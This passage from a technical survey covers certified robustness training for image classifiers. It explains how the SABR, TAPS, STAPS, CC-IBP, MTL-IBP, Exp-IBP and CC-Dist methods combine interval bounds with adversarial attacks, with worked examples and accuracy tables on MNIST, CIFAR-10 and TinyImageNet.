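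Shi and colleagues had instead assumed that the centres are symmetric around zero, so that a ReLU layer always halves the average radius. This is realistic at the start of training but not later. Müller and colleagues found that 74% of the ReLUs in an IBP-trained network were off for any given image. A ReLU layer would then multiply the radius of a very small box by about 0.26 and that of a very large one by 0.5. Over the six ReLU layers of CNN7, this difference could compound to a factor of about 50, though real boxes fall between these extremes.

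The theorem covers only the average radius and a single ReLU layer. The evidence for whole networks is experimental. The loss from interval bounds rose roughly exponentially with box size in networks trained with IBP or SABR, but only slightly faster than linearly in a network trained with PGD. Müller and colleagues attribute the slower growth to the PGD network's many unstable ReLUs, for which the growth rate is already close to its limit of one half.

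### Results

The table compares SABR with the best earlier methods on CIFAR-10, which were IBP-R at the small radius and the improved IBP at the large one. SABR and the improved IBP used CNN7, while IBP-R used smaller networks.

| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | 51.4% | 27.9% |
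| SABR | 79.2% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 35.1% |

SABR was the first of these methods to do well at both radii. On TinyImageNet at 1/255 it reached 28.9% standard and 20.5% certified accuracy, almost three points above IBP on each. On MNIST, IBP already had a certified accuracy of 98.0% at radius 0.1 and 93.1% at radius 0.3, and SABR improved each by about 0.3 points.

Müller and colleagues also ran MN-BaB on older networks to check whether SABR's lead at 2/255 came from the verifier. COLT's certified accuracy rose only to 61.0%. CROWN-IBP's rose from 54.0% to 58.2%, and no verifier could have raised it above 59.6%, the network's accuracy under PGD attack, which is still below SABR's certified accuracy.

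SABR's lead over IBP-R is less certain because the networks differed in size. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, later trained IBP-R on CNN7. At 2/255 it reached 78.4% standard accuracy and 60.9% certified accuracy (about two points below SABR). On a small network like those used for COLT and IBP-R, IBP-R did better, with 62.0% certified accuracy against SABR's 57.7%.

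### The position of the box

With λ = 0.05 and a perturbation radius of 2/255, the box has a radius of a tenth of a brightness step. Müller and colleagues tried different positions for the box and certified the first 1,000 test images.

| Position of the box | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Around a PGD attack (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Around a one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
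| Around a PGD attack, allowed to stick out of the ball | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| Around the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Around a random point in the ball | 84.1% | 28.3% |

Moving the box away from the attack more than halved certified accuracy, so narrow intervals are not enough without an attack that finds the weak part of the ball. The attack doesn't need to be very strong, since a single-step attack lost less than three points. Not moving the box inward slightly improved certification and slightly reduced standard accuracy.

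The SABR paper also tested replacing the interval bounds with CROWN-IBP's tighter ones, keeping the same box around the attack. Certified accuracy fell to 56.7%, while standard accuracy was almost unchanged at 80.3%. The paradox that looser bounds train better therefore held even in a box this small.

Another test compared the gradients of the SABR and IBP training losses with those of the ordinary loss, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. The average over the test images was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP. A training step that lowers the SABR loss is therefore more likely than one that lowers the IBP loss to improve standard accuracy as well.

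### Why SABR needs a strong verifier

The best choice of λ depends on the verifier. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with values from 0.0125 to 1 and certified each in three ways: with intervals, with DeepPoly, which uses the same kind of linear bounds as CROWN, and with MN-BaB. At λ = 1, which is plain IBP training, the three gave similar results. As λ decreased, the accuracy certified by intervals dropped quickly, even though SABR trains with intervals, and the accuracy certified by DeepPoly dropped more slowly. Judged by either of these verifiers, small boxes made certified training worse. With MN-BaB, certified accuracy first increased, because the networks were becoming more accurate, and then decreased once they were too loosely constrained to certify.

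The state of the ReLUs helps to explain this. The table gives averages over the layers and test images of CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255.

| Training | On at the attacked or original image | Unstable over the whole ball |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.2% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 65.5% |

A SABR-trained network has nearly as many working units as a PGD-trained one, and over a third more than an IBP-trained one. It has far fewer unstable units than the PGD network but three times as many as the IBP network, which is why intervals fail on it. CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs. If the averages held in every layer, about 2,700 would be unstable after IBP training, 8,400 after SABR and 150,000 after PGD. Branch and bound can often finish with thousands of unstable units, since tight bounds settle most cases without splitting them, but 150,000 is too many. The PGD figure is probably too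 high, because Müller and colleagues identified unstable units using interval bounds, which are very loose on a PGD-trained network.

MN-BaB's stronger proof takes much more compute than an interval check. Training SABR on CIFAR-10 took about seven hours on one graphics card, and certifying the test set with MN-BaB took about 28 hours on a faster one. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still rank SABR among the best methods at small radii, especially for standard accuracy, but argue that the field should aim for networks that take little compute to verify instead of relying on ever longer time limits.

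### The small gain at 8/255

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, SABR's certified accuracy was 0.16 points higher than IBP's, a difference of 16 of the 10,000 test images. But when Müller and colleagues certified both networks with the MN-BaB verifier, IBP was slightly ahead, at 35.30% to SABR's 35.25%. SABR did gain about three points of standard accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev later retuned SABR in *CTBENCH* (2024), which raised its certified accuracy by 0.8 points at 2/255 but only 0.2 at 8/255. SortNet, a network whose design limits how much its output can change, had already reached 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255 in 2022.

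The likely reason is that SABR has to use large boxes at 8/255. With λ = 0.7 the box has a radius of 5.6/255, which is 28 times the 0.2/255 used for the network at the smaller perturbation radius. Mao, Müller and colleagues measured the effect using tightness, which they define as the width of the narrowest possible output interval divided by the width of the interval IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. They found that tightness depended mainly on the size of the box propagated in training, λε, and much less on ε itself.

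| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At 2/255 the networks with the loosest intervals have the highest certified accuracy, because the verifier can make up for the looseness. At 8/255 IBP-R still has the loosest intervals but has the lowest certified accuracy. SABR is almost the same method as IBP at this radius, with nearly exact intervals and a certified accuracy only 0.2 points higher, but its standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) on this network is 48.2%, against 42.2% for IBP.

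## 2023: TAPS splits the network between bounds and attacks

SABR shrinks the box at the input but still sends it through every layer, so the intervals keep widening on the way to the output. In May 2023, an ETH Zurich team that included three of SABR's four developers proposed keeping the full ball at the input and stopping the interval bounds partway through the network. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) called the method TAPS, short for training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks.

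### Bounds first, then an attack

TAPS splits the network into a feature extractor followed by a classifier. For each training image, IBP propagates the whole ball through the extractor and computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every value at the split, which together define a box. PGD then searches this box for a point p with a low margin, and the margin at p goes into the cross-entropy loss.

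The two parts make errors in opposite directions. The box contains every output the extractor can produce for images in the ball, but also combinations that no image produces, so the loss at its worst point is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. PGD may miss that point and find one with a lower loss. The resulting loss can therefore be above or below the true worst-case loss, unlike the loss in adversarial training, which is a lower bound. The TAPS loss can't exceed the IBP loss, because no point in the box has a margin below IBP's bound.

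The two-pixel example shows both cases. The extractor computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the image is (1, 0) and ε is 0.5, so IBP puts both units between 0 and 2. Suppose the classifier now computes

margin = 4 − ReLU(h₁ − h₂) − 3 · ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

For images in the ball, h₁ − h₂ equals 2x₂ and lies between −1 and 1, so the smallest margin is 1. In the box, h₁ − h₂ ranges from −2 to 2. PGD ends at (2, 0), with a margin of 2, if it starts where h₁ is larger, and at (0, 2), with a margin of −2, if it starts where h₂ is larger. IBP gives a lower bound of −4 because it allows both ReLUs to reach 2 at once.

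| Estimate of the worst case | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| IBP through the whole network | −4 | 4.02 |
| TAPS, attack ends at (0, 2) | −2 | 2.13 |
| True worst case | 1 | 0.31 |
| TAPS, attack ends at (2, 0) | 2 | 0.13 |

In the last row, the box makes the worst margin 3 too low and the attack finds a margin 4 above that, so the estimate is only 1 too high. Because the estimate can be too high, TAPS, like SABR, leaves certification to a verifier after training.

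### A linear classifier gains nothing

If a single linear layer follows the cut, each margin is a weighted sum of the values in the box. The sum is smallest when values with positive weights are at their lower limits and values with negative weights are at their upper limits. PGD moves directly to this corner because the gradient never changes sign, and IBP computes the margin at the same corner. In their study of interval tightness, Mao and colleagues prove that interval bounds are exact for one linear layer. TAPS therefore has the same loss as IBP if every rival class has its own attack. In the earlier version of the example, with margin h₁ − h₂ + 1.5, the attack ends at h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, where the margin is −0.5, the same as IBP's bound.

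A ReLU layer directly after the cut doesn't change this, because it acts on each value separately and so turns one box into another. IBP becomes loose when a linear layer mixes the values, a ReLU layer follows, and a second linear layer mixes the results. The smallest useful classifier therefore has one ReLU layer with a linear layer on each side, as in the example above.

Even this small classifier can avoid a lot of looseness. According to the formula in the tightness study, IBP intervals are about 18 times as wide as necessary for two randomly initialized linear layers with 500 units between them.

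### The gradient connector

The extractor also needs a gradient from the attack. Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the point p, but the extractor outputs the limits l and u. These affect p only through PGD's projection step, which moves a value back when it crosses a limit. Backpropagation through this step passes the full gradient to a limit if p lies exactly on it and nothing otherwise. Mao and colleagues call this the binary connector.

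This rule fails for two reasons. Many values of p lie strictly inside their intervals, so most limits may get no gradient. The rule also switches abruptly. Suppose the loss peaks where some value of p is 0.3. A lower limit of 0.3 receives the full gradient, but a lower limit of 0.2999 receives none.

TAPS instead defines an artificial gradient, the gradient connector:

∂pᵢ/∂lᵢ = max(0, 1 − (pᵢ − lᵢ) / (c(uᵢ − lᵢ)))

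∂pᵢ/∂uᵢ = max(0, 1 − (uᵢ − pᵢ) / (c(uᵢ − lᵢ)))

Multiplying these by the gradient for pᵢ gives the gradients for the two limits, which flow back through IBP to the extractor's weights. The formula assumes that the limits of one value don't affect where the attack puts another. Apart from the starting point, this is exactly true for a one-step attack and only approximately true for longer ones.

The parameter c sets how far a point can be from a bound and still pass gradient to it. The table shows the gradients for the lower and upper bounds of the interval [0, 2].

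| Position of pᵢ | Binary connector | Linear connector (c = 1) | TAPS (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

With c = 1, a point next to the lower limit still changes the upper limit, which makes little sense. The value 0.5 is the largest that avoids this. Mao and colleagues trained networks with different values of c and found that TAPS accuracy, the share of images on which all the attacks at the cut fail, was highest at c = 0.5. The binary connector did badly on both TAPS accuracy and standard accuracy.

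TAPS differs from COLT mainly in its connector. COLT has no gradient from its hidden-layer attacks to the earlier layers, so it has to train in stages, which Mao and colleagues report takes almost two days for a four-layer network. COLT's loss penalizes unstable ReLUs, so their claim that it never trains the early layers for tight bounds is slightly too strong, but the penalty has a weak effect. On the tightness scale, where 1 means that IBP is exact, a COLT network at 2/255 scores 0.009, compared with 0.001 after PGD training and 0.182 after SABR.

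TAPS trains both parts together, so the extractor learns to produce tighter boxes while the classifier learns to handle the impossible points that remain. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 35.1% certified accuracy with a larger network than COLT's, which reached 27.5%. At 2/255, it reached 61.6%, only about half a point more than COLT's network when MN-BaB certifies both, and its standard accuracy was three points lower.

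### A separate attack for each class

An ordinary PGD attack looks for one point with a high cross-entropy loss. This can miss misclassified points. Suppose there are two rival classes and the attack can reach three points, with these margins against the two rivals:

| Point | Margins | Cross-entropy loss | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.03 | yes |
| B | −0.1 and 3 | 0.77 | no |
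| C | 3 and −0.1 | 0.77 | no |

The attack picks A, which the network classifies correctly, because two small margins raise the loss more than one slightly negative margin. TAPS runs a separate attack on the margin for each rival class. It finds −0.1 for both, which gives a loss of 1.17. A certificate has to bound the smallest margin for each rival class, and each attack targets one of these.

Mao and colleagues compared separate attacks with a single attack on MNIST at radius 0.3 and found that separate attacks mattered mostly for stability. With three or six ReLU layers after the cut, they raised certified accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. With one ReLU layer, training with the single attack collapsed to 31.5% standard accuracy, while separate attacks gave the best network in the comparison, with 93.6% certified accuracy.

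### A precise loss is not enough

Mao and colleagues measured how close the TAPS loss comes to the worst-case loss on a small MNIST network, using an exact solver as Müller and colleagues had done for SABR. They compared IBP, a 50-step PGD attack with three restarts, SABR with λ = 0.4 and TAPS on the whole test set. SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. TAPS also had the smallest average absolute error, in which errors above and below the true value cannot cancel, and its error varied least from image to image. The ranking held for networks trained with other methods.

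Nobody can compute the exact worst case for CNN7, but comparing TAPS accuracy with certified accuracy gives an indirect check. On average, the two differed by 0.3 points across the CIFAR-10 networks, with a correlation of 0.997, and by 1.2 points on MNIST. Mao and colleagues therefore used TAPS accuracy to choose between networks without running the verifier on each.

However, training on this precise loss alone produced networks that the verifier could not handle. The full method multiplies two losses:

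loss = TAPS loss × IBP loss

Multiplying the TAPS and IBP losses is meant to give each image a low value on at least one of them, so that intervals cover the easy images and the attack covers the harder ones. In practice this holds only loosely, because TAPS multiplies the averages over a batch of images to reduce noise. By the product rule, the gradient has a TAPS part and an IBP part. Mao and colleagues usually make the weight of the TAPS part relative to the IBP part five times what it is in the plain product. Until ε reaches its final value, they use only the IBP loss with Shi and colleagues' warm-up penalties, so on CIFAR-10 they use the TAPS loss only for the last 80 of 160 passes.

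The table shows the effect of this weight on MNIST at 0.3. The last two rows cover only the part of the test set that the verifier finished in two days.

| Training | Standard | Under attack | Certified | Verification time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.60% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
| Weight 1 | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% | 4.5 s |
| Weight 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
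| Weight 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 15.7 s |
| Weight 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS loss alone | 98.50% | 94.50% | 17.50% | 817 s |

When the IBP part becomes too weak, certified accuracy collapses, but accuracy under attack barely changes. A close estimate of the worst case makes a network robust, and the IBP loss keeps the network's intervals narrow enough to prove that robustness.

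### Where to cut

Moving the cut towards the input leaves more layers to the attack and constrains the network less. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with every possible number of its six ReLU layers after the cut. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

| ReLU layers after the cut | Standard, 2/255 | Certified by MN-BaB, 2/255 | Certified by intervals, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified by MN-BaB, 8/255 |
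|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (IBP) | 67.27% | 56.14% | 53.54% | 48.15% | 34.60% |
| 1 | 70.10% | 57.48% | 41.86% | 49.76% | 35.10% |
| 2 | 70.74% | 57.39% | 40.24% | 47.28% | 33.12% |
| 3 | 71.88% | 58.23% | 34.41% | 48.76% | 33.12% |
| 4 | 72.45% | 59.47% | 31.88% | 50.19% | 34.35% |
| 5 | 75.09% | 61.56% | 24.36% | 50.20% | 33.72% |
| 6 | 75.40% | 61.11% | 24.90% | 51.03% | 34.44% |

At 2/255, TAPS with five ReLU layers after the cut reached 5.4 points more certified accuracy than IBP. This gain depends on MN-BaB, because the share of inputs that interval bounds can certify fell by more than half. At 8/255, TAPS beat IBP only with one ReLU layer after the cut, and only by half a point.

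Poor optimization explains part of the failure at 8/255. A network can be tested with a different cut from the one used in training. If training works, the network trained with a given cut should have the highest TAPS accuracy at that cut. This was true at 2/255. At 8/255, the network trained with one ReLU layer after the cut had the highest accuracy at every test cut, including those used to train the other networks. Better weights for those cuts existed, but training did not find them, much as hBox gave worse results than IBP in Jovanović and colleagues' experiments.

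### STAPS

TAPS loosens the constraint only on the layers after the cut, while SABR loosens it on all layers. Because intervals widen with depth, a SABR box small enough for the later layers may constrain the early ones too little. Mao and colleagues combined the two methods in STAPS, which runs TAPS on SABR's small box instead of the full ball and replaces the IBP loss in the product with SABR's loss. With no ReLU layer after the cut, STAPS is the same as SABR.

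In the example with the new classifier, SABR's box with λ = 0.5 gives h₁ a range of 0.25 to 1.25 and h₂ a range of 0.75 to 1.75. Continuing with IBP gives a margin of −1. If an attack inside the box ends at (0.25, 1.75), the margin is −0.5. The true margin is 1, and the successful TAPS attack on the full ball gave −2.

For CIFAR-10, STAPS used the same box sizes as SABR and one ReLU layer after the cut.

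### Results against SABR

The table compares the published figures on CNN7. SABR's come from its original paper.

| Dataset and radius | SABR standard | SABR certified | TAPS standard | TAPS certified | STAPS standard | STAPS certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23% | 98.22% | 99.19% | 98.39% | 99.15% | 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75% | 93.40% | 97.94% | 93.62% | 98.53% | 93.51% |
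| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24% | 62.84% | 75.09% | 61.56% | 79.76% | 62.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38% | 35.13% | 49.76% | 35.10% | 52.82% | 34.65% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.85% | 20.46% | 28.34% | 20.82% | 28.98% | 22.16% |

TAPS had 0.2 to 0.4 points higher certified accuracy than SABR on MNIST and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.3 points behind at 2/255 and level at 8/255. Its standard accuracy was lower than SABR's in all five settings, by more than four points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. STAPS had higher certified accuracy than SABR in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it was half a point behind. Its lead was 1.7 points on TinyImageNet and at most 0.2 points in the other three settings.

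Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. Mao and colleagues repeated the best method in each MNIST and CIFAR-10 setting three times, but did not repeat the TinyImageNet runs. STAPS averaged 62.72% certified accuracy at 2/255 (standard deviation 0.23 points), slightly below SABR's published figure. TAPS averaged 34.57% at 8/255, below both SABR and the 34.97% that Shi and colleagues had reported for IBP. TAPS kept its lead on MNIST at 0.3, averaging 93.57% (standard deviation 0.02 points), but the lead amounts to 17 test images in 10,000. When Mao and colleagues later retuned the main methods in *CTBENCH*, TAPS was the only one whose certified accuracy at 2/255 fell, to 61.27%.

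The published gains over IBP also come partly from the verifier and the training recipe. On TinyImageNet, TAPS was three points above Shi and colleagues' 17.9%. But an IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained and certified themselves reached 19.7%, which reduces TAPS's lead to 1.1 points.

### Training time

Each incorrect class needs its own attack, so a CIFAR-10 image needs 9 attacks and a TinyImageNet image needs 199. The table gives the hours for one run on one graphics card.

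| Dataset and radius | TAPS training | TAPS certification | STAPS training | STAPS certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 11.8 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 3.4 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.2 | 46.2 | 13.2 | 110.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 21.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 85.0 | 6.5 | 239.3 | 9.8 |

SABR took about seven hours to train on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so TAPS took more than five times as long for a worse result. A weaker attack would probably save much of this time. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS reached 93.36% certified accuracy with a single attack step, 93.62% with 20 steps and 93.46% with 100, all above IBP's 93.15%.

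The ten-day STAPS run on TinyImageNet used two ReLU layers after the cut. With one layer, training took about four days and certified accuracy was 22.04%, only 0.12 points lower.

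## 2023 to 2026: blending attack and bound, and learning from a teacher

A much simpler proposal came out in the same month as TAPS. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) argued that how a loss combines an attack with interval bounds matters little, as long as one parameter can move it from pure attack to pure interval bounds. Their three losses, all weighted averages, did about as well as SABR on CIFAR-10 and much better than the published SABR and STAPS results on TinyImageNet. Two methods from 2026 kept the averages and added a second network as a teacher.

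### Expressive losses

Let L_adv be the cross-entropy loss at the attacked image and L_IBP the loss computed from interval bounds on the whole ball. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses L_α, with α between 0 and 1, expressive if:

- L₀ equals L_adv and L₁ equals L_IBP;
- L_α always lies between L_adv and L_IBP;
- L_α rises continuously as α grows.

Such a loss is unsound for any α below 1, so a verifier must prove the network's robustness after training. As with SABR's λ, a small α gives an accurate network that is hard to verify, and the best value depends on the verifier and the radius.

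The paper builds three expressive losses. CC-IBP averages the margins (CC stands for convex combination, a weighted average). For each rival class it takes

(1 − α) · margin at the attacked image + α · IBP lower limit on the margin

and puts the results into the cross-entropy loss. MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, averages the two losses:

(1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

Exp-IBP averages their logarithms, which puts α in the exponents:

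L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

At α = 1/2, the Exp-IBP loss is the square root of L_adv × L_IBP, which is similar in form to the loss in TAPS, which multiplies two losses.

In the two-pixel example, the margin at the attacked image is 0.5, the IBP limit is −0.5, and the three losses are nearly equal. They differ much more when the interval bounds are very loose, as in a network trained mainly against attacks. The table adds a made-up case with one rival class, a margin of 2 at the attacked image and an IBP limit of −100.

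| Loss | Margins 0.5 and −0.5, α = 0.5 | Margins 2 and −100, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| CC-IBP | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| IBP only | 0.97 | 100 |

With the same α, MTL-IBP penalizes poor interval bounds the most and Exp-IBP the least. De Palma and colleagues proved that the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than either of the other two. The values of α they chose for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fit this ordering: 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. CC-IBP works class by class, so a large margin against a rival class at the attacked image can offset a poor interval bound for that class, whereas MTL-IBP adds the whole IBP loss whatever the attack finds.

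SABR also meets the definition, with λ in the role of α, and ranges from PGD training to IBP training. As λ grows, each SABR box contains all the smaller ones, so the IBP lower bounds on the margins can only fall and the loss can only rise. The proof doesn't cover ReLU shrinking, which can leave the loss below L_IBP even at λ = 1. TAPS also ranges from an attack to IBP, but only in steps of one layer.

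The recipe for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 doesn't strictly meet the definition either. As in IBP-R, its attack searches a ball of radius 4.2/255, while the interval bounds cover only 2/255, so an attacked image outside the smaller ball can have a higher loss than L_IBP.

The weighted sum predates MTL-IBP. Gowal and colleagues had mixed the IBP loss with the ordinary loss, and in 2021 Fan and Li tried an equally weighted sum of L_adv and L_IBP as a baseline inside a layer-by-layer scheme like COLT's. With intervals alone, their network had a certified accuracy of 26.2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MTL-IBP reached 34.6% with the same equal weights, and De Palma and colleagues credit the gain to dropping the layer-by-layer stages and using the initialization and warm-up penalties of Shi and colleagues. De Palma and colleagues were the first to treat α as the main thing to tune.

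### Certified accuracy as α varies

De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with many values of α and ran certification on the first 1,000 test images. Standard accuracy fell steadily as α grew, for all three losses and at both radii. Accuracy certified by branch and bound sometimes rose and then fell. At 8/255, the best compromise between standard and certified accuracy was near α = 0.5 for every loss. At 2/255, it was near 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, while Exp-IBP worked well only when α was very close to 0.1.

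The table combines results from several papers to show the whole curve at 2/255. The first row is De Palma's PGD-trained network from 2026, certified on 500 images. The middle rows are CC-IBP networks, and the last is the IBP network from the TAPS paper. The recipes differ, so only the curve's overall shape means much.

| α | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (attack only) | 88.23% | 1.2% |
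| 0.003 | 81.93% | 61.12% |
| 0.01 | 79.95% | 63.70% |
| 1 (IBP only) | 67.27% | 56.14% |

As α decreases from 1, certified accuracy rises by more than seven points to a peak and then collapses. The peak is very close to the collapse because an interval loss weighted at only 1% is enough to make a network verifiable.

CC-IBP's best network at 2/255 needs a stronger verifier than interval bounds, which certified none of the 10,000 test images. Adding CROWN's linear bounds raised the figure to 52.4%, and branch and bound, with up to 30 minutes per image, raised it to 63.8%. At 8/255, intervals alone certified 34.0%, and branch and bound added only 1.3 points.

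### What is left of SABR and TAPS

The table compares the weighted averages with the two more elaborate methods on CNN7. "SABR, retuned" refers to the results De Palma and colleagues got after retuning SABR.

| Method | Standard, CIFAR-10 2/255 | Certified, CIFAR-10 2/255 | Standard, TinyImageNet 1/255 | Certified, TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR, original | 79.24% | 62.84% | 28.85% | 20.46% |
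| STAPS | 79.76% | 62.98% | 28.98% | 22.16% |
| SABR, retuned | 79.69% | 63.33% | 38.68% | 25.85% |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% | 63.78% | 38.61% | 26.39% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 37.56% | 26.09% |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61% | 61.65% | 38.71% | 26.18% |

On TinyImageNet, the averages beat STAPS by about four points of certified accuracy and nine or ten points of standard accuracy. But SABR did almost as well with the same tuning. Müller and colleagues had used λ = 0.4 on this dataset, while the retuned version uses 0.01 and a 50 times heavier penalty on large weights. Most of the apparent progress on TinyImageNet thus came from settings that SABR could have used in 2022.

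At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the three losses reached between 35.0% and 35.4% certified accuracy, compared with 35.0% for the improved IBP and 35.1% for SABR. Repeated runs of CC-IBP alone ranged from 34.7% to 35.3%, so these differences are mostly noise. Standard accuracy did improve, from 48.9% with IBP and 52.4% with SABR to about 54%.

The averages also needed less computation. CC-IBP trained in about 5 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18 hours on TinyImageNet, while TAPS and STAPS had taken roughly 3 to 13 times as long, though on different hardware. Outside CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the new losses needed only one attack step.

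The attack itself is necessary, at least at small radii. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked image in CC-IBP with the original and raised α to compensate, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 63.8% to 38.8%. At 8/255 it fell only from 35.3% to 33.2%, and standard accuracy rose by four points.

These results undermine Müller, Mao and their colleagues' argument for their methods, that a training loss should approximate the worst-case loss as closely as possible. To test this argument, De Palma and colleagues held back a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR with five values of α at each radius. They estimated the worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin of 100 held-back images. At 2/255, the α that gave the closest approximation was 0.003 for both CC-IBP and SABR. The α with the lowest sum of ordinary and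 branch-and-bound loss was 0.01 for both. At this value the training loss overestimated the worst-case loss, but certified accuracy on the test set was 2.6 points higher for CC-IBP and 3.3 points higher for SABR.

The evidence at 8/255 is less clear, because the closest approximation gave CC-IBP and SABR slightly higher certified accuracy but lower standard accuracy (for SABR, 35.0% certified and 52.0% standard, against 33.5% and 57.2%). Branch and bound run for 15 seconds is also less precise at this radius, so a loss that seems too low might be close to the true worst case.

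One objection to the main table is that De Palma and colleagues picked its settings on the test images, as most papers in the field do. In the same study, settings picked on the held-back images gave CC-IBP 63.70% at 2/255 instead of 63.78%, so the choice of images made little difference there.

It is less certain that expressiveness explains the good results. Exp-IBP meets the definition but was still about two points behind CC-IBP in certified accuracy at 2/255. IBP-R doesn't meet it, because it adds a penalty on unstable ReLUs to an adversarial loss and never becomes IBP training. Yet when De Palma retuned IBP-R on TinyImageNet in 2026, it averaged 41.1% standard and 26.0% certified accuracy, against 41.3% and 26.5% for CC-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it was still 2.7 points behind in certified accuracy. A method probably needs an attack and an adjustable way to tighten the intervals, and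 careful tuning seems to matter more than the exact form of the loss.

### CC-Dist: copying a teacher's features

Once the losses were equally good, De Palma turned to knowledge distillation for further gains. In this method, a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher network. The teacher here is one of the PGD-trained CNN7 networks described earlier, which are accurate but very hard to certify.

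The method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks just before their last layer, where CNN7 has 512 values, or features. For each feature i it computes

aᵢ = (1 − α) · value at the attacked image + α · IBP lower limit

bᵢ = (1 − α) · value at the attacked image + α · IBP upper limit

The teacher's value for the unaltered image is tᵢ. The loss is

CC-IBP loss + β · Σ max( (aᵢ − tᵢ)², (bᵢ − tᵢ)² )

with β equal to 5 divided by the number of features. Suppose a feature of the student is 2 at the attacked image, IBP puts it between 0 and 10, and the teacher's value is 3. With α = 0.01, the interval from a to b runs from 1.98 to 2.08, and the penalty is 1.02² = 1.04. With α = 0.5, it runs from 1 to 6, and the penalty is 3² = 9. A large α therefore penalizes wide intervals as well as wrong values.

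The penalty is structured like an expressive loss. At α = 0 it is the squared distance to the teacher at the attacked image, and at α = 1 it is an upper bound on that distance over the whole ball. Only a linear layer follows the features, so passing the limits a and b through it gives exactly the mixed margins that CC-IBP uses. Both parts of the loss therefore act on the same intervals.

The table gives averages over six runs. The CC-IBP rows use the same code without the teacher.

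| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |

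At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, all three accuracies improved by more than the variation between runs, but at 8/255 only standard accuracy did. CC-Dist also gained on ImageNet64. CC-IBP had already improved on TinyImageNet since 2023, from 38.6% to 41.3% standard accuracy, because De Palma lowered α from 0.01 to 0.003. This gain was slightly larger than the one from adding the teacher.

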